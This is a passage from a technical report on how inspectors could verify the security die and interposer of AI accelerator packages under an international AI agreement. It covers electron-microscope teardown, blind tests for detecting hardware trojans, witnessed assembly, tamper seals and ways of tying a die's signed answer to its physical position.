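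Proving afterwards which chip the images came from is harder. A thinned die can't complete a challenge-response test, and Flashbots worries that someone could frame a manufacturer with pictures of a different chip. The workshop participants suggested doing the analysis in public, like a vote recount. Under a treaty, the host and the inspector could both watch the work from the sealed package to the microscope. If the serial number is stored in fuses, the images might also show it, though someone could have programmed the same number into another die.

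### From package to bare silicon

The laboratory first records everything that the teardown will destroy. It should run the challenge-response test and collect the signed firmware measurements before taking any X-ray images, because X-rays can corrupt stored data. It can then take acoustic images before removing the cooler and any lid. If mould compound covers the security die, a precision milling machine can cut down to it with an accuracy of about two micrometres, according to Xi and colleagues. Acid is another common way to remove the compound, but it can attack the copper in the bumps and wiring, which the inspector also needs to see.

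To get evidence about the connection, the laboratory has to preserve the microbumps and interposer while it frees the die. It can then remove the interposer's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. The images would let the inspector follow each wire and look for a bypass, which an X-ray image of a sealed package shows only in part. Interposer wires are much wider than those on a die, so pixels 100 nanometres across would probably be small enough. At two microseconds per pixel, one layer of a current 4,700-square-millimetre interposer would take about 11 days. The laboratory would also have to avoid exposing the compute die's circuits, which its maker will want to keep secret.

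Engineers can approach the freed security die from the front or from the back, which gives access to the transistors. Xi and colleagues describe a method called Trojan Scanner, in which a milling machine thins the silicon to ten micrometres, polishing thins it to one, and an ion beam removes the rest. The surface has to be level to within 100 nanometres, or one part in 50,000 across a five-millimetre die. Otherwise, some areas wear away before others come into view.

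The laboratory images the wiring from the front. It strips one layer, photographs the next and repeats this down to the transistors. Copper and the insulation around it erode at different rates under an ion beam, which leaves the surface uneven. For 10-nanometre chips, engineers in RAVEN, IARPA's chip-imaging programme, added water vapour, which sticks to the surface and evens out the rates. They were then able to remove layers across the full chip. Variations in brightness along the wires still made it hard for conventional software to trace them.

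### Imaging time

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a focused beam of electrons over a surface and measures the electrons that come back from each point. It resolves details of a few nanometres or less, but imaging a large area takes a long time. The table gives rough times for one layer of a security die five millimetres on a side, again at two microseconds per pixel. These times exclude moving the sample and imaging the overlaps between neighbouring pictures. The last column assumes a multi-beam microscope, which scans many small areas at once. Commercial models have up to 91 beams.

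| Pixel width | Data per layer | One beam | 91 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 0.25 terabytes | 6 days | 1.5 hours |
| 5 nm | 1 terabyte | 23 days | 6 hours |
| 2 nm | 6 terabytes | 145 days | 38 hours |
| 1 nm | 25 terabytes | 19 months | 6 days |

Pixels of 5 to 10 nanometres are probably fine enough for a 28-nanometre chip, while the most advanced processes may need pixels of about 1 nanometre. A complete record of a 28-nanometre die might require 20 images to cover ten wiring layers and the vertical contacts between them. With 5-nanometre pixels, that would take about 15 months with one beam or five days with 91 beams. The upper layers are coarser, so the actual times should be shorter. Even 15 months is far shorter than the 136 years extrapolated for X-ray ptychography at a resolution fine enough to follow the lowest metal layer.

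The 91-beam figures are ideal ones. *Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM* (2019) presents such microscopes as a way to speed up reverse engineering, but reports only preliminary image-processing tests. Advanced electron microscopes cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, according to Flashbots, and multi-beam models cost considerably more, though cost is less of an obstacle for a government.

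### Red Team vs. Blue Team

Good images are useful only if someone can find one changed gate among millions. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study presented in 2023, tested this on four chips made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre technology. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the method. One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the finished chips and their layouts. Moos altered the layout files because the chips couldn't be changed after manufacture. (Holler and colleagues did the same in their X-ray test.) Moos's colleagues then looked for mismatches without being told what or where they were.

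Puschner, Moos and colleagues released the images and altered files in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. Each file contains ten swaps, in which one cell (a standard building block, such as a logic gate) replaces another of the same size. Four of the ten swaps involved filler cells, and six involved working gates.

The team prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods and took several thousand overlapping images of the lowest layers from the back. Software joined the images and laid them over the layout, which was difficult because the two had to line up precisely. The software then compared each gate with a reference picture of the type named in the layout. If the overall appearance was inconclusive, it compared the vias, small vertical contacts that show up as bright dots.

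The team found 37 of the 40 swaps. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where six gates had been swapped. There were also about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) gives the false alarms for each chip and reports the results of applying a new method to the same images.

| Chip | 2023: swaps found | 2023: false alarms | 2026: gate swaps found | 2026: false alarms |
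|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for infrared inspection, because the searchers worked blind and their mistakes were counted. But the test was small, so finding all 30 swaps on the three older chips is still consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 10 percent. Moos also didn't choose the swaps to be as hard to see as possible, which a hostile factory presumably would. The images covered only the lowest layers, so the test provides no evidence about changes to the wiring above them.

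Dirt was also a problem, because a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. An inspector would have to count every hidden row as unchecked, and might suspect the host's technicians if the dirt covered something important. The Bochum researchers recommend working in a clean room with a microscope made for imaging chips.

The false alarms would be manageable on chips of this size, but a security die could be much larger. At the same overall rate, a die with ten million cells would produce about 3,300 false alarms. At five minutes each, an analyst would need nearly seven working weeks to check them. Comparing several dies would help, because random noise rarely affects the same cell on two dies, while a trojan in the masks appears in the same place on every die. However, a change made to a single die would not repeat either, so the inspector couldn't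 dismiss every alarm that appears on only one die.

### Gates that look the same

The Bochum team hoped that better images and machine learning would catch the changes it had missed at 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, tested whether poor images had caused the misses. They took 50 examples of each type of cell, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then compared pairs of cells that have the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias in matching positions. A pair with 12 of 16 vias matching scores 0.75, and a pair with identical patterns scores 1.

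The average score was 0.35 to 0.37 for the three older chips and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre chip. Five pairs scored 1 at 28 nanometres, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres and none at 65. Most look-alikes are a gate and its logical opposite. Sharper images of the same layers wouldn't separate identical via patterns, and Dorschel and colleagues doubt that a human analyst would do better than the software. In a design exercise, they found that swapping a handful of gates for their look-alikes could disable a small processor's access controls without changing its wiring. They did not have the altered design manufactured.

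The paper's new detection method checks whether a cell fits another type better than the one named in the layout. It found all 24 swapped gates from the 2023 test, including the three missed at 28 nanometres, but this wasn't a blind trial because the results of that test were already known. The paper reports that the method reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but its table shows a reduction on only two. On the 65-nanometre chip, bright flaws in the images looked like vias and produced thousands of alarms.

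The designer can avoid the look-alikes by telling the design software not to use the nine types of cell that form the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres. In a test on a small processor, this increased area by 0.013 percent and power by 0.022 percent. The factory could still insert one of the nine, but only in place of a cell that looks different. Checking a whole cell library for such pairs takes a few days at most. For the 28-nanometre chip, the computing took about a day on a laptop, followed by two to four hours of manual review.

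### Which process to choose

These results favour an older process for the security die. The 40-nanometre chip had the fewest highly similar cells, and both methods found all of its swaps with few false alarms. But a gate at 40 nanometres takes up about twice the area of one at 28, so a die of the same size could do less work. Huang's preferred 22- or 28-nanometre technology may be a reasonable compromise if the designers exclude the look-alike cells. The researchers examined only one cell library at each size, so a different 28-nanometre library might be better or worse. It would make sense to check the actual library before committing to a factory.

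There is much less evidence for chips made below 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even harder to tell apart, because tighter designs are more regular, but they imaged nothing smaller than 28. The RAVEN work shows that laboratories can expose and photograph the layers of a 10-nanometre chip, but not that they can find a swapped gate in the photographs. An interlock fast enough for an accelerator's memory traffic might need a process of 10 nanometres or smaller, and no comparable blind test supports an inspector's conclusions at that scale.

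### Getting a layout to compare with

The comparison also needs a layout file, which the factory may not let the designers publish. Flashbots explains that layouts contain details of the factory's standard cells, which confidentiality agreements usually protect. A security die's layout can therefore be secret even when its source code is public. The most advanced process with openly available cell designs that Flashbots mentions is SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, which would make the die large and slow.

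Flashbots suggests letting a group of verifiers see the secret files. They would confirm that the layout follows from the public design and that images of a few chips match the layout. Other inspectors could then use those images as their reference without needing the files. But if the factory chooses the verifiers, a rival government may not believe them. A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the verifiers, though Flashbots is unsure whether the computation would be practical.

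The Bochum dataset suggests a simpler compromise that a factory might accept. Its published layouts give only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label for its type, and this was enough to find the swaps. But the software takes its reference pictures from the chip itself. If the factory had altered every cell of one type in the same way, the reference would contain the alteration too, and the altered cells would not stand out. An inspector would need the true cell designs, or images of a trusted chip from the same library, to rule that out.

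### Changes beneath the wiring

Some changes, such as altering a transistor's doping, leave every wire and via in place. Huang expected electron microscopes to miss such changes, and ordinary images like those from Bochum would miss them. Flashbots, by contrast, states that destructive analysis can detect even trojans of this kind. The published evidence supports a position in between. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in 2014 that some electron-microscope techniques make differences in doping visible. Dorschel and colleagues accept this, but expect images of that quality to be costly and difficult to obtain across a whole die.

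An inspector could use the special imaging only on the parts of the die where a small change would do the most damage. The circuits that create the private key are an obvious choice, since a hidden weakness there could let someone predict the keys of all 10,000 dies. These circuits also occupy only a small part of the die. The rest would get ordinary imaging, which might miss a change in doping.

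### What the teardown destroys

A teardown may show which fuses have blown, but it provides almost no other evidence about stored state. Thinning or ion beams may disturb the charge that holds firmware or keys in flash memory. To check the firmware, the inspector has to rely on signed measurements collected before the package was opened. A teardown does give the inspector better reason to believe the signed measurements from unopened packages, if the start-up code built into the circuits is correct in the sampled dies and the other dies came from the same masks.

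The evidence about the connection is also incomplete. Images can show a continuous metal path from the security die to the compute die, but not whether the compute die sends its data along that path when it runs. A crack in a microbump might have been there in the data centre, or the grinding might have caused it. Electrical tests before the teardown could help distinguish the two cases, but nobody can repeat them afterwards.

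The host also loses the accelerator, including its working compute dies and memory. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, a sample of 50 would cost $2 million in hardware. This is a small fraction of the cost of 10,000 accelerators, but the host would pay it again at every round of sampling. Packages that failed the factory's final test would be cheaper to open, and if the factory used only one set of masks, inspecting their security dies would reveal a trojan in those masks just as well. These packages would be of little use for detecting other kinds of cheating, because the host knows they will never reach a data centre and could put unaltered dies and wiring in all of them.

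## The case for watching assembly and designing for inspection

A teardown destroys one of the host's accelerators because the packaging plant has already covered the security die when the inspector arrives. During assembly, the die lies on the interposer with its back exposed, and anyone beside the machine can photograph it. Inspectors who watched this stage and then kept track of the package would have less to verify later. Designers could also help by making the die easy to inspect and putting it where instruments can reach it.

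### The Oxford objection to later inspection

The main argument for starting early comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025). They doubt that even a state with extensive resources could prove that a leading-edge chip complies with an agreement without destroying the chip. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all while keeping the chip working. Destroying a few chips to inspect them doesn't prove that the rest comply, since there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical.

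Harack and colleagues see two ways around this. The first is for rival states to make the chip together, with each side checking the design and fabrication. They expect fierce resistance to this, because companies such as TSMC and Nvidia owe part of their lead to trade secrets, and their governments would see exposure as an economic and even a military risk. The second is to keep leading-edge chips outside the trust boundary, which encloses the parts that must behave as specified for the verification to work. They cite the 2024 flexHEG report, which places the AI chip outside that boundary.

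The objection is therefore mainly about the compute die. Harack and colleagues accept that inspectors can reliably image simpler chips, meaning single-layer chips with much larger features. In support, they cite a close look at the gates of Intel's Pentium, a 1990s processor. They leave the practical limit to future work, and a 28-nanometre security die with ten wiring layers is well beyond the simple chips they describe.

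The Bochum team's blind test suggests that inspection can work on chips more advanced than the Pentium, at least when the chips are opened. No comparable result exists for an intact 28-nanometre die, so the objection still partly applies to the security die. Without opening it, an inspector can probably rule out large changes but not small ones.

The objection also applies to the wiring. Even a simple security die sits on an interposer that belongs to a leading-edge product, and a bypass would be in that interposer or its joints. The amount of traffic also matters, because an interlock has to keep up with the network links between AI chips. Harack and colleagues expect chips that inspectors can verify to lag furthest behind in those links and in AI computing.

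### Stricter checks for the parts that matter most

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), including Harack, extend the argument to all of chip production. Their threat model covers design through manufacturing, and they find that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend overlapping defences in tiers, with the strongest assurance for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most harm. Neutral third parties would carry out the verification, and manufacturers would share data in ways that protect their secrets.

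In a scheme like this, the security die would belong in the top tier, because the inspector relies on it for claims about everything the compute die does. It is also one of the easier parts to check. The interposer probably belongs there too, although its maker has more to keep confidential. The compute die could be in a lower tier, provided all its traffic passes through the security die.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) uses a similar idea for military chips. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* describes three levels of assurance, based on how much national harm would follow if a system failed or an adversary subverted it, and on how critical the chip is to that system. On 25 August 2026, NSA and the Joint Federated Assurance Center, a US defence body for hardware and software assurance, released two reports on custom chips. One catalogues threats in 18 categories. The other covers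 the first level of assurance, and reports on the other two levels are to follow, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

These reports are only partly useful for an accelerator package. According to Rambus, a company that sells security circuits for chips, the first-level report considers a compromise possible during dicing, packaging and delivery, among other stages. But that report mainly covers packages with a single die. Multi-chip modules, 3D packaging and firmware are outside its primary scope. It also applies to systems whose failure would leave essential capabilities available, so a security die that a treaty depends on would presumably need a higher level.

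The US Department of Defense has long required that custom military chips come from accredited suppliers using accredited processes. According to Rambus, the accreditation covers packaging and assembly as well as design and fabrication. This is a form of supervised manufacture, but a single government does the supervising, and a rival has little reason to accept its assurances. An AI agreement would need inspectors from both sides in the plant, or a neutral body that both trust. If the plant is in Taiwan, where TSMC does much of its advanced packaging, a third government would have to agree too.

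### A witnessed assembly, step by step

No one has published a procedure for witnessing the assembly of a package like this. One for the 10,000 audited dies in the example might work as follows.

1. **Seal the trays.** After the electrical tests, the auditors put the dies in numbered trays and seal them. With 100 dies to a tray, unit 4,127 would be in slot 27 of tray 42. Both sides photograph the seals and travel with the trays.
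2. **Count the dies in.** At the plant, inspectors check the seals and count the dies. They also send a challenge to a few dies from each tray, because a count can't distinguish an audited die from a substitute.
3. **Check the bare interposers.** X-ray images are clearer at this stage because the solder bumps that cause streaks aren't there yet. Inspectors image a random selection and compare the wiring with the design, if they have it.
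4. **Watch the placement.** A machine lifts each die from its slot and sets it on an interposer, while cameras record the whole movement. In CoWoS, the interposers are still part of a wafer at this point. A wafer 300 millimetres across has room for about nine of the current size, so the job takes about 1,100 wafers. The log has to include every other die the machine places, or an extra one could go unnoticed.
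5. **Take images before anything covers the dies.** A full infrared scan takes half an hour per die, and the plant is unlikely to hold every wafer that long. Inspectors could photograph the outline and position of every security die and scan a few hundred in full.
6. **Account for the scrap.** Inspectors trace every die that didn't end up in a working accelerator.
7. **Seal the finished package.** Once the package has passed its final test, inspectors challenge the security die again, apply a seal and record a fingerprint.

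The scrap has to balance:

dies in = dies in good packages + dies in rejected packages + broken dies + unused dies

If 10,000 dies go in, the figures might be 9,750, 180, 50 and 20. Inspectors have to account for each die individually, by number, because someone could keep an audited die and hand back a lookalike without changing the total. A loose or rejected die that still works can answer a challenge, but a broken one can't, so both sides should collect the pieces and destroy them together.

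If a die goes missing anyway, the inspector can strike its public key from the list so that its answers no longer count. Losing a die is therefore less serious than losing nuclear material, which stays dangerous after it is lost. Inspectors can also count dies exactly, so measurement error can't hide a small loss.

Chip companies want better records for their own reasons. *Silicon Provenance*, an article from SEMI, the semiconductor industry's trade association, describes a "digital thread" from the raw wafer to the finished device. Digital signatures or hashes would tie the design files and manufacturing data to the silicon, and independent parties would validate the record. The article presents this as a way to prevent substitution, which seems too strong, because a signature shows only that nobody has changed a log entry since the plant signed it. Confirming that the entry was accurate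 when it was signed requires a trusted observer at the machine.

Witnessing assembly is labour-intensive, since keeping ten inspectors on duty around the clock takes a staff of nearly 50. Still, it is easier to staff a few packaging plants than every data centre, and each accelerator goes through assembly only once. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect all the world's AI chips in detail on a rapid schedule, citing an estimate that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre processors in 2023.

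### Seals as evidence of continuity

A seal can be simple. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and photographs as a low-tech way to identify chips that inspectors check only rarely. An inspector would spread glitter in clear glue across the seam between the lid and the substrate, then photograph it from several angles. The flakes settle at random, and lifting the lid tears the pattern. To hide that they had opened the package, someone would have to put hundreds of flakes back in the same positions and at the same angles.

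The seal can't sit between the lid and the cooler, where it would trap heat. It also has to survive around 240 °C, the temperature the package reaches when a plant solders it to a circuit board. That may be hot enough to remelt the microbumps, so inspectors might have to wait until after mounting to record a bump fingerprint of the kind BumpPrint uses. They would then have to guard the packages at the board factory too. A package without a lid has no lid seam to seal. Inspectors could seal the cooler's screws instead, but they would have to return whenever a technician replaced the cooler.

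An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the package since the inspector applied it. Like a bump fingerprint, it provides no evidence about what was inside at the time, so it is most useful after a witnessed assembly.

Harack and colleagues also warn that tamper evidence is very difficult to achieve against a state with plenty of time and money. An inspector would do better to combine several unrelated signs, such as the glitter, the bump fingerprint and the die's private key, because the host would then have to defeat all of them. Inside the data centre, the Oxford report suggests overlapping cameras, acoustic detectors and motion sensors, which could detect tampering without revealing what the chips are computing. The report argues that most such measures would not weaken the host's security.

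### What custody saves, and what a gap costs

With unbroken custody, inspectors can tear down security dies before assembly. Fifty bare dies made on an older process would probably cost a few hundred dollars in total, compared with about $2 million for 50 finished accelerators. If inspectors choose the sample of dies at random from the batch and then follow the rest into the packages, the result applies to those packages too, so one sample per batch may be enough.

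Infrared inspection also becomes easier, since nobody has to remove a cooler. On later visits, inspectors could run a challenge and check the seal, and X-ray only the packages that fail either. However, watching assembly doesn't reveal a trojan in the factory's masks, which is already in the dies when they reach the plant. It also doesn't prevent the host from changing the firmware afterwards, or ensure that a wire both sides saw in place carries the traffic it is supposed to.

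| Where the record breaks | What could have changed | What the inspector can do |
|---|---|---|
| A tray arrives with a broken seal | Any of its 100 dies | Withdraw the tray, or test every die again and take some apart |
| Nobody watched some wafers before the dies were covered | The dies, their joints and any extra parts | Challenge and image them before covering, or treat the packages as unwitnessed |
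| A rejected package disappears | No other package, but a genuine die is loose | Strike its key from the list |
| A seal fails in the data centre | Anything in that package | Use the tests for sealed packages, then a teardown if doubts remain |

How much harm a gap in observation does depends on how many parts it affects and whether they are still accessible. If one tray out of 100 goes unwatched, the inspector can leave out that 1 percent of the batch, but if all 100 spend a night in an unguarded storeroom, the whole batch is affected. It therefore makes sense to seal small groups separately and put extra guards on the stages where many parts are together. A gap after the lid goes on is the hardest to repair, because the inspector then has only the methods that work on a sealed package, and the earlier watching no longer proves much about that package.

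*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), examines what happens when adversaries at different stages work together. The threat is more severe when access is combined with knowledge of the design. The design of an openly audited security die is already public, so even a short gap in observation is a risk, because anyone with a few hours' access to the parts could have studied the design for years.

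### Designing the die for inspection

Some of the most useful design changes are very small. For example, designers could add metal alignment marks to the corners of the security die and to the interposer beneath it. These would help software line up an image with the layout, which the Bochum team found difficult. Four marks, each 50 micrometres square, would take up 0.04 percent of a die five millimetres on a side. Inspectors could also use an X-ray to measure the offset between the die's marks and the interposer's. A replacement die is unlikely to have exactly the same offset, although the differences are probably too small to identify a package on their own.

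A regular layout also makes changes easier to see, though it may not prevent them. Designers can leave out cells that look alike, fill the empty space with a known pattern and connect all the spare gates to the self-test. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) measures how well layout defences protect against a dishonest factory. The researchers tested more than 60 layouts of three open-source designs against four trojans. Every defence left the design vulnerable, and some had no effect. Designers could use the framework's software to compare candidate layouts of the security die, but someone would still have to inspect the finished chips.

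Heat is the main drawback of making the interlock on an older process. Suppose it takes one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) to receive a bit, check it and pass it on, which is probably optimistic for 28-nanometre technology. An interlock on the MI455X's outward links would handle 4.5 terabytes per second and use about 36 watts. On the memory links, at 23.3 terabytes per second, it would use about 186 watts. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts and its main die covers 814 square millimetres, which is a little under one watt per square millimetre. At that power density, the outward interlock would need a die of about 42 square millimetres and the memory interlock more than 200.

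The larger figure would make a small security die big, with more circuits to audit and more area to scan. An older process is therefore a reasonable choice for a die that handles outward links, and an even easier choice for one that only takes measurements. It looks like a poor fit for a die that filters all the memory traffic, because the designers would have to either use a faster process and accept weaker inspection or slow the accelerator down.

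The best place for the security die, for inspection, is probably the edge of the interposer, with no other die above or below it. A die five millimetres on a side takes up about 0.5 percent of a 4,700-square-millimetre interposer, or about 1 percent with a clear margin of one millimetre all around. But the die also has to be close to whatever it connects to, because UCIe, an industry standard for connecting chiplets, specifies its densest links for distances of up to two millimetres. The edge therefore suits an interlock on the outward links, which leave through the edge anyway, much better than one on the memory.

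Designers should make the security die as thick as its neighbours, so that grinding the package flat exposes its back, and should keep metal off the back so that inspectors can see it clearly. They could also leave an opening in the lid. A die that only takes measurements might run cool enough to work without touching the cooler, and an inspector could then photograph it without taking the accelerator apart. A die drawing 36 watts would need cooling, so someone would have to remove the cooler first.

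An opening that helps an inspector photograph the circuits also helps someone trying to read the private key. Laboratories that try to extract secrets from chips often work through the back of the die, because the wiring blocks the front. A removable cover with its own seal might be a reasonable compromise, since inspectors would need access only occasionally.

### Keeping the host's secrets

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. The Oxford report is optimistic about human inspectors because they, too, can verify without revealing everything. Someone who walks through a data centre sees the layout, equipment and cables, which are mostly what they came to see, while an X-ray machine or electron microscope can record much more.

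An X-ray of the bumps probably won't teach a rival government much about a commercial accelerator, since it can buy one and open it in its own laboratory. The risk of revealing the design is more serious for chips that a country makes only for itself. Inspectors can at least scan the accelerator with its power off and its memory cleared, so that they can't learn anything about the computing work.

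A metal mask can keep the beam away from the compute die, which is better than cropping the image afterwards because the instrument never collects the sensitive part. In laminography, the mask can't separate adjacent dies perfectly because the beam passes through at a slant. At LamNI's angle of 61 degrees, a ray moves about 1.3 millimetres sideways as it crosses a die 0.7 millimetres thick. If the security die is right beside the compute die, either the host has to let a strip of the compute die into the image or the inspector has to give up a strip of the security die. The one-millimetre margin around the die would remove most of this conflict.

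A packaging plant's secrets include its materials, machine settings and yields. The plant could cover the machines that inspectors don't need to see and keep the cameras pointed at the trays and the placement arm. Yield is harder to hide, because anyone with the figures needed to account for the scrap can calculate it. A neutral body, such as one of the third-party authorities that Ilhan and colleagues propose, could do the accounting and tell the two governments only whether it balanced.

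Arms control offers some precedents. Harack and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have accepted limited access, covers over sensitive objects, and measurements of weight and external dimensions in place of a direct look. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of US and Soviet missiles, relied on specially developed equipment that let US inspectors confirm that missiles leaving a Soviet factory complied. Work on this equipment began years before the treaty was signed. The Oxford report predicts that negotiators will have to devise comparable measures for AI hardware before and during the talks.

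Researchers in nuclear warhead verification have developed the idea further with the "information barrier", in which an instrument takes a detailed measurement, compares it with a stored reference and shows only whether the two match. For a security die, the instrument could compare the bumps and outline with the audited reference, show a green or red light and erase the scan. However, the inspector could not study unexpected details, and the instrument would check only for differences its designers had thought of.

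### Whose instrument?

The green light is convincing only if both sides trust the machine that produces it. If the host supplies the machine, the inspector has to worry about a hidden setting that passes every package. If the inspector supplies it, the host may suspect that it stores the scans or uses a high enough radiation dose to damage the accelerators. Since the machine also contains computer chips, verifying them could be as hard for the two sides as verifying the chips in the accelerator.

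One answer is for the two sides to build the machines jointly and choose among them at random. Suppose the host has rigged five of ten supposedly identical scanners. If the inspector takes four home at random and can recognise a rigged one, the host has only a 2.4 percent chance of escaping detection. Rigging a single scanner makes detection less likely, but the inspector then has only a 10 percent chance of picking that scanner for the actual work. The host can also take some scanners apart to look for hidden storage. After that, both sides need to seal the remaining machines and use them only when both are present.

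The electronics that compare bump positions can also be simple. Comparing a list of positions takes very little computing power, so old, slow chips that both sides can inspect would be enough. Reconstructing the scanner's 3D image is harder to simplify because it takes fast processors to finish in a few minutes. It is also the step where the software handles the most sensitive data.

Alternatively, each side could bring its own instrument. Harack and colleagues raise this possibility for monitoring data-centre networks, where two or more independently designed systems that neither side fully trusts would record the same traffic. A third system from a neutral party could help flag a mismatch. For package scans, each side would measure the same bumps, publish a hash of its results and then reveal them. Two scans are never identical, so the sides would have to agree beforehand how much difference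 to allow. The host would also need to protect its secrets from the inspector's machine, perhaps with a mask and a rule that the machine never leaves the site.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, go further and try to do without a processor that both sides trust. They would put taps on every wire carrying information into or out of a data centre. The taps would compute hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the matching data and have it examined in a facility that keeps it private. Taps on cables are much easier to reach than a die inside a package, but they cover only traffic that crosses the data centre's boundary. A security die beside the compute die could check what a single accelerator does.

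## Whether an electrical answer can be tied to a physical die

An answer to the inspector's challenge is evidence about an accelerator only if it comes from the security die beside the compute die. A signature and an image don't establish this, even together. A correct signature shows that somebody could use unit 4,127's private key when the inspector sent the challenge, but the key could have been anywhere. An image can show that a die with the right outline and bumps is in the package, but the signature may still have come from another device.

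Much of the disagreement over whether to use electrical testing or imaging depends on whether inspectors can tie an electrical answer to a particular physical die. If they can, a cheap weekly challenge could provide most of the verification needed after assembly. Otherwise, they have to rely on having watched someone place the die, and on seals that show nobody has touched it since.

*Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) traces the problem to a puzzle that the mathematician John Conway posed in 1976. A little girl plays two chess grandmasters by post and passes each one's moves to the other, so she either wins one game or draws both. Each grandmaster receives expert moves and is wrong only about who is making them. An inspector who receives a valid signature could similarly be wrong about which die produced it.

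Several kinds of measurement might tie the electrical answer to a physical die. Most of the experiments use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. Large FPGAs contain several dies on an interposer.

| What the inspector measures | Reference needed | Shown on a multi-die package? |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to answer | The fastest reply a genuine die can give | No |
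| Heat, light or power use during an answer | The die's position and normal activity | Only for finding defects |
| Impedance of the shared power network | A recording from the same package in good condition | Yes, on an FPGA |
| Signal delay in the wires between dies | An earlier recording from the same package | Yes, on FPGAs |
| Continuity of those wires | A list of the wires that should exist | Yes, in factory testing |

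### Timing the answer

Bank cards and wireless car keys face the same problem, and one remedy is distance bounding, which Brands and Chaum introduced in the 1990s. The verifier times the reply and rejects it if it arrives too late. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) gives the limit, which in slightly different symbols is

*T* = 2*d*/*c* + *p*

where *d* is the greatest distance allowed, *c* is the speed of the signal and *p* is the time allowed for processing.

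Signals in package wiring travel at roughly half the speed of light, or 15 centimetres per nanosecond, so a trip of five centimetres and back takes about 0.67 nanoseconds. If a small security die needs a millisecond to sign a message, signing takes 1.5 million times as long as the trip. A 1 percent variation in the signing time would be long enough for a signal to travel 750 metres and back.

Distance-bounding protocols therefore keep slow arithmetic out of the timed part. The verifier repeatedly sends a single random bit, and the device answers each with a single bit. *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2009) stresses that the device has to reply immediately for the bound to be tight. In a well-known version by Hancke and Kuhn, both sides prepare the possible replies from a shared secret. A shared secret suits a bank card but not two rival governments,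 who would have the same problem with a shared database of PUF answers. Most other versions authenticate the device over a separate, untimed channel, according to *Quantifying pervasive authentication* (2009). Those versions could therefore use a public key instead of a shared secret.

Even a one-bit reply is slow on the scale of a package. At one gigahertz, a clock cycle lasts long enough for a signal to travel 7.5 centimetres and back, which is more than the width of a current interposer. The inspector would also need a direct wire to the security die. If the challenge went through the host's processor, it might be delayed by a microsecond, long enough for a signal to travel 75 metres and back.

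*Quantifying pervasive authentication* adds the condition that a timed reply authenticates its sender only if no adversary can be too close. An accelerator can't meet this condition because the untrusted compute die is millimetres from the security die. Timing might rule out a reply from another building, but it can't show which of a dozen dies in the package replied.

### Watching the die while it answers

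An inspector could also send challenges in a random on-off pattern and look for the same pattern of activity at the security die's position. Lock-in thermography works similarly.

Heat spreads sideways through silicon, which limits how precisely the camera can locate its source. If the die heats and cools *f* times a second, the temperature ripple fades by a factor of about 2.7 over a distance of √(α/(π*f*)), where α is about 0.9 square centimetres per second for silicon. That distance is 1.7 millimetres at 10 cycles per second and 0.5 millimetres at 100. Either would be short enough to distinguish a five-millimetre die from its neighbours, though faster switching weakens the ripple.

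The cooler is a bigger obstacle because someone has to remove it, and the compute die then has to stay idle during the test. Switching transistors also emit faint infrared light, which gives a sharper picture than heat, but the camera needs a clear view of bare silicon to capture it.

Measuring the power supply from outside avoids removing the cooler, but loses most of the information about position. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes how counterfeit detection compares a chip's electrical measurements with a known-good baseline, or with the normal spread for that type of chip, and flags outliers. This can show that a chip is unusual, but not which die in a package signed a message, especially if signing uses a tenth of a watt and the accelerator can draw 1,400 watts.

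A matching pattern of heat or light would show that something at the right position is active when challenges arrive, but not that it computes the answers. Activity that depends on the private key would be better evidence, but designers of security chips try hard to suppress it because an attacker could use it to recover the key.

### ChipletQuake

Dies that share a power supply affect each other through it. The supply's impedance, which is its opposition to alternating current, depends on all the metal and transistors attached to it, including idle circuits. The voltage regulator and board components dominate the impedance at low frequencies, while the interposer and the dies matter more at hundreds of megahertz.

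*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) used this effect to let one die examine its neighbour and the interposer without exchanging signals with the neighbour. A grant programme for flexHEG mechanisms partly funded the work, so its subject is unusually close to the problem of the security die.

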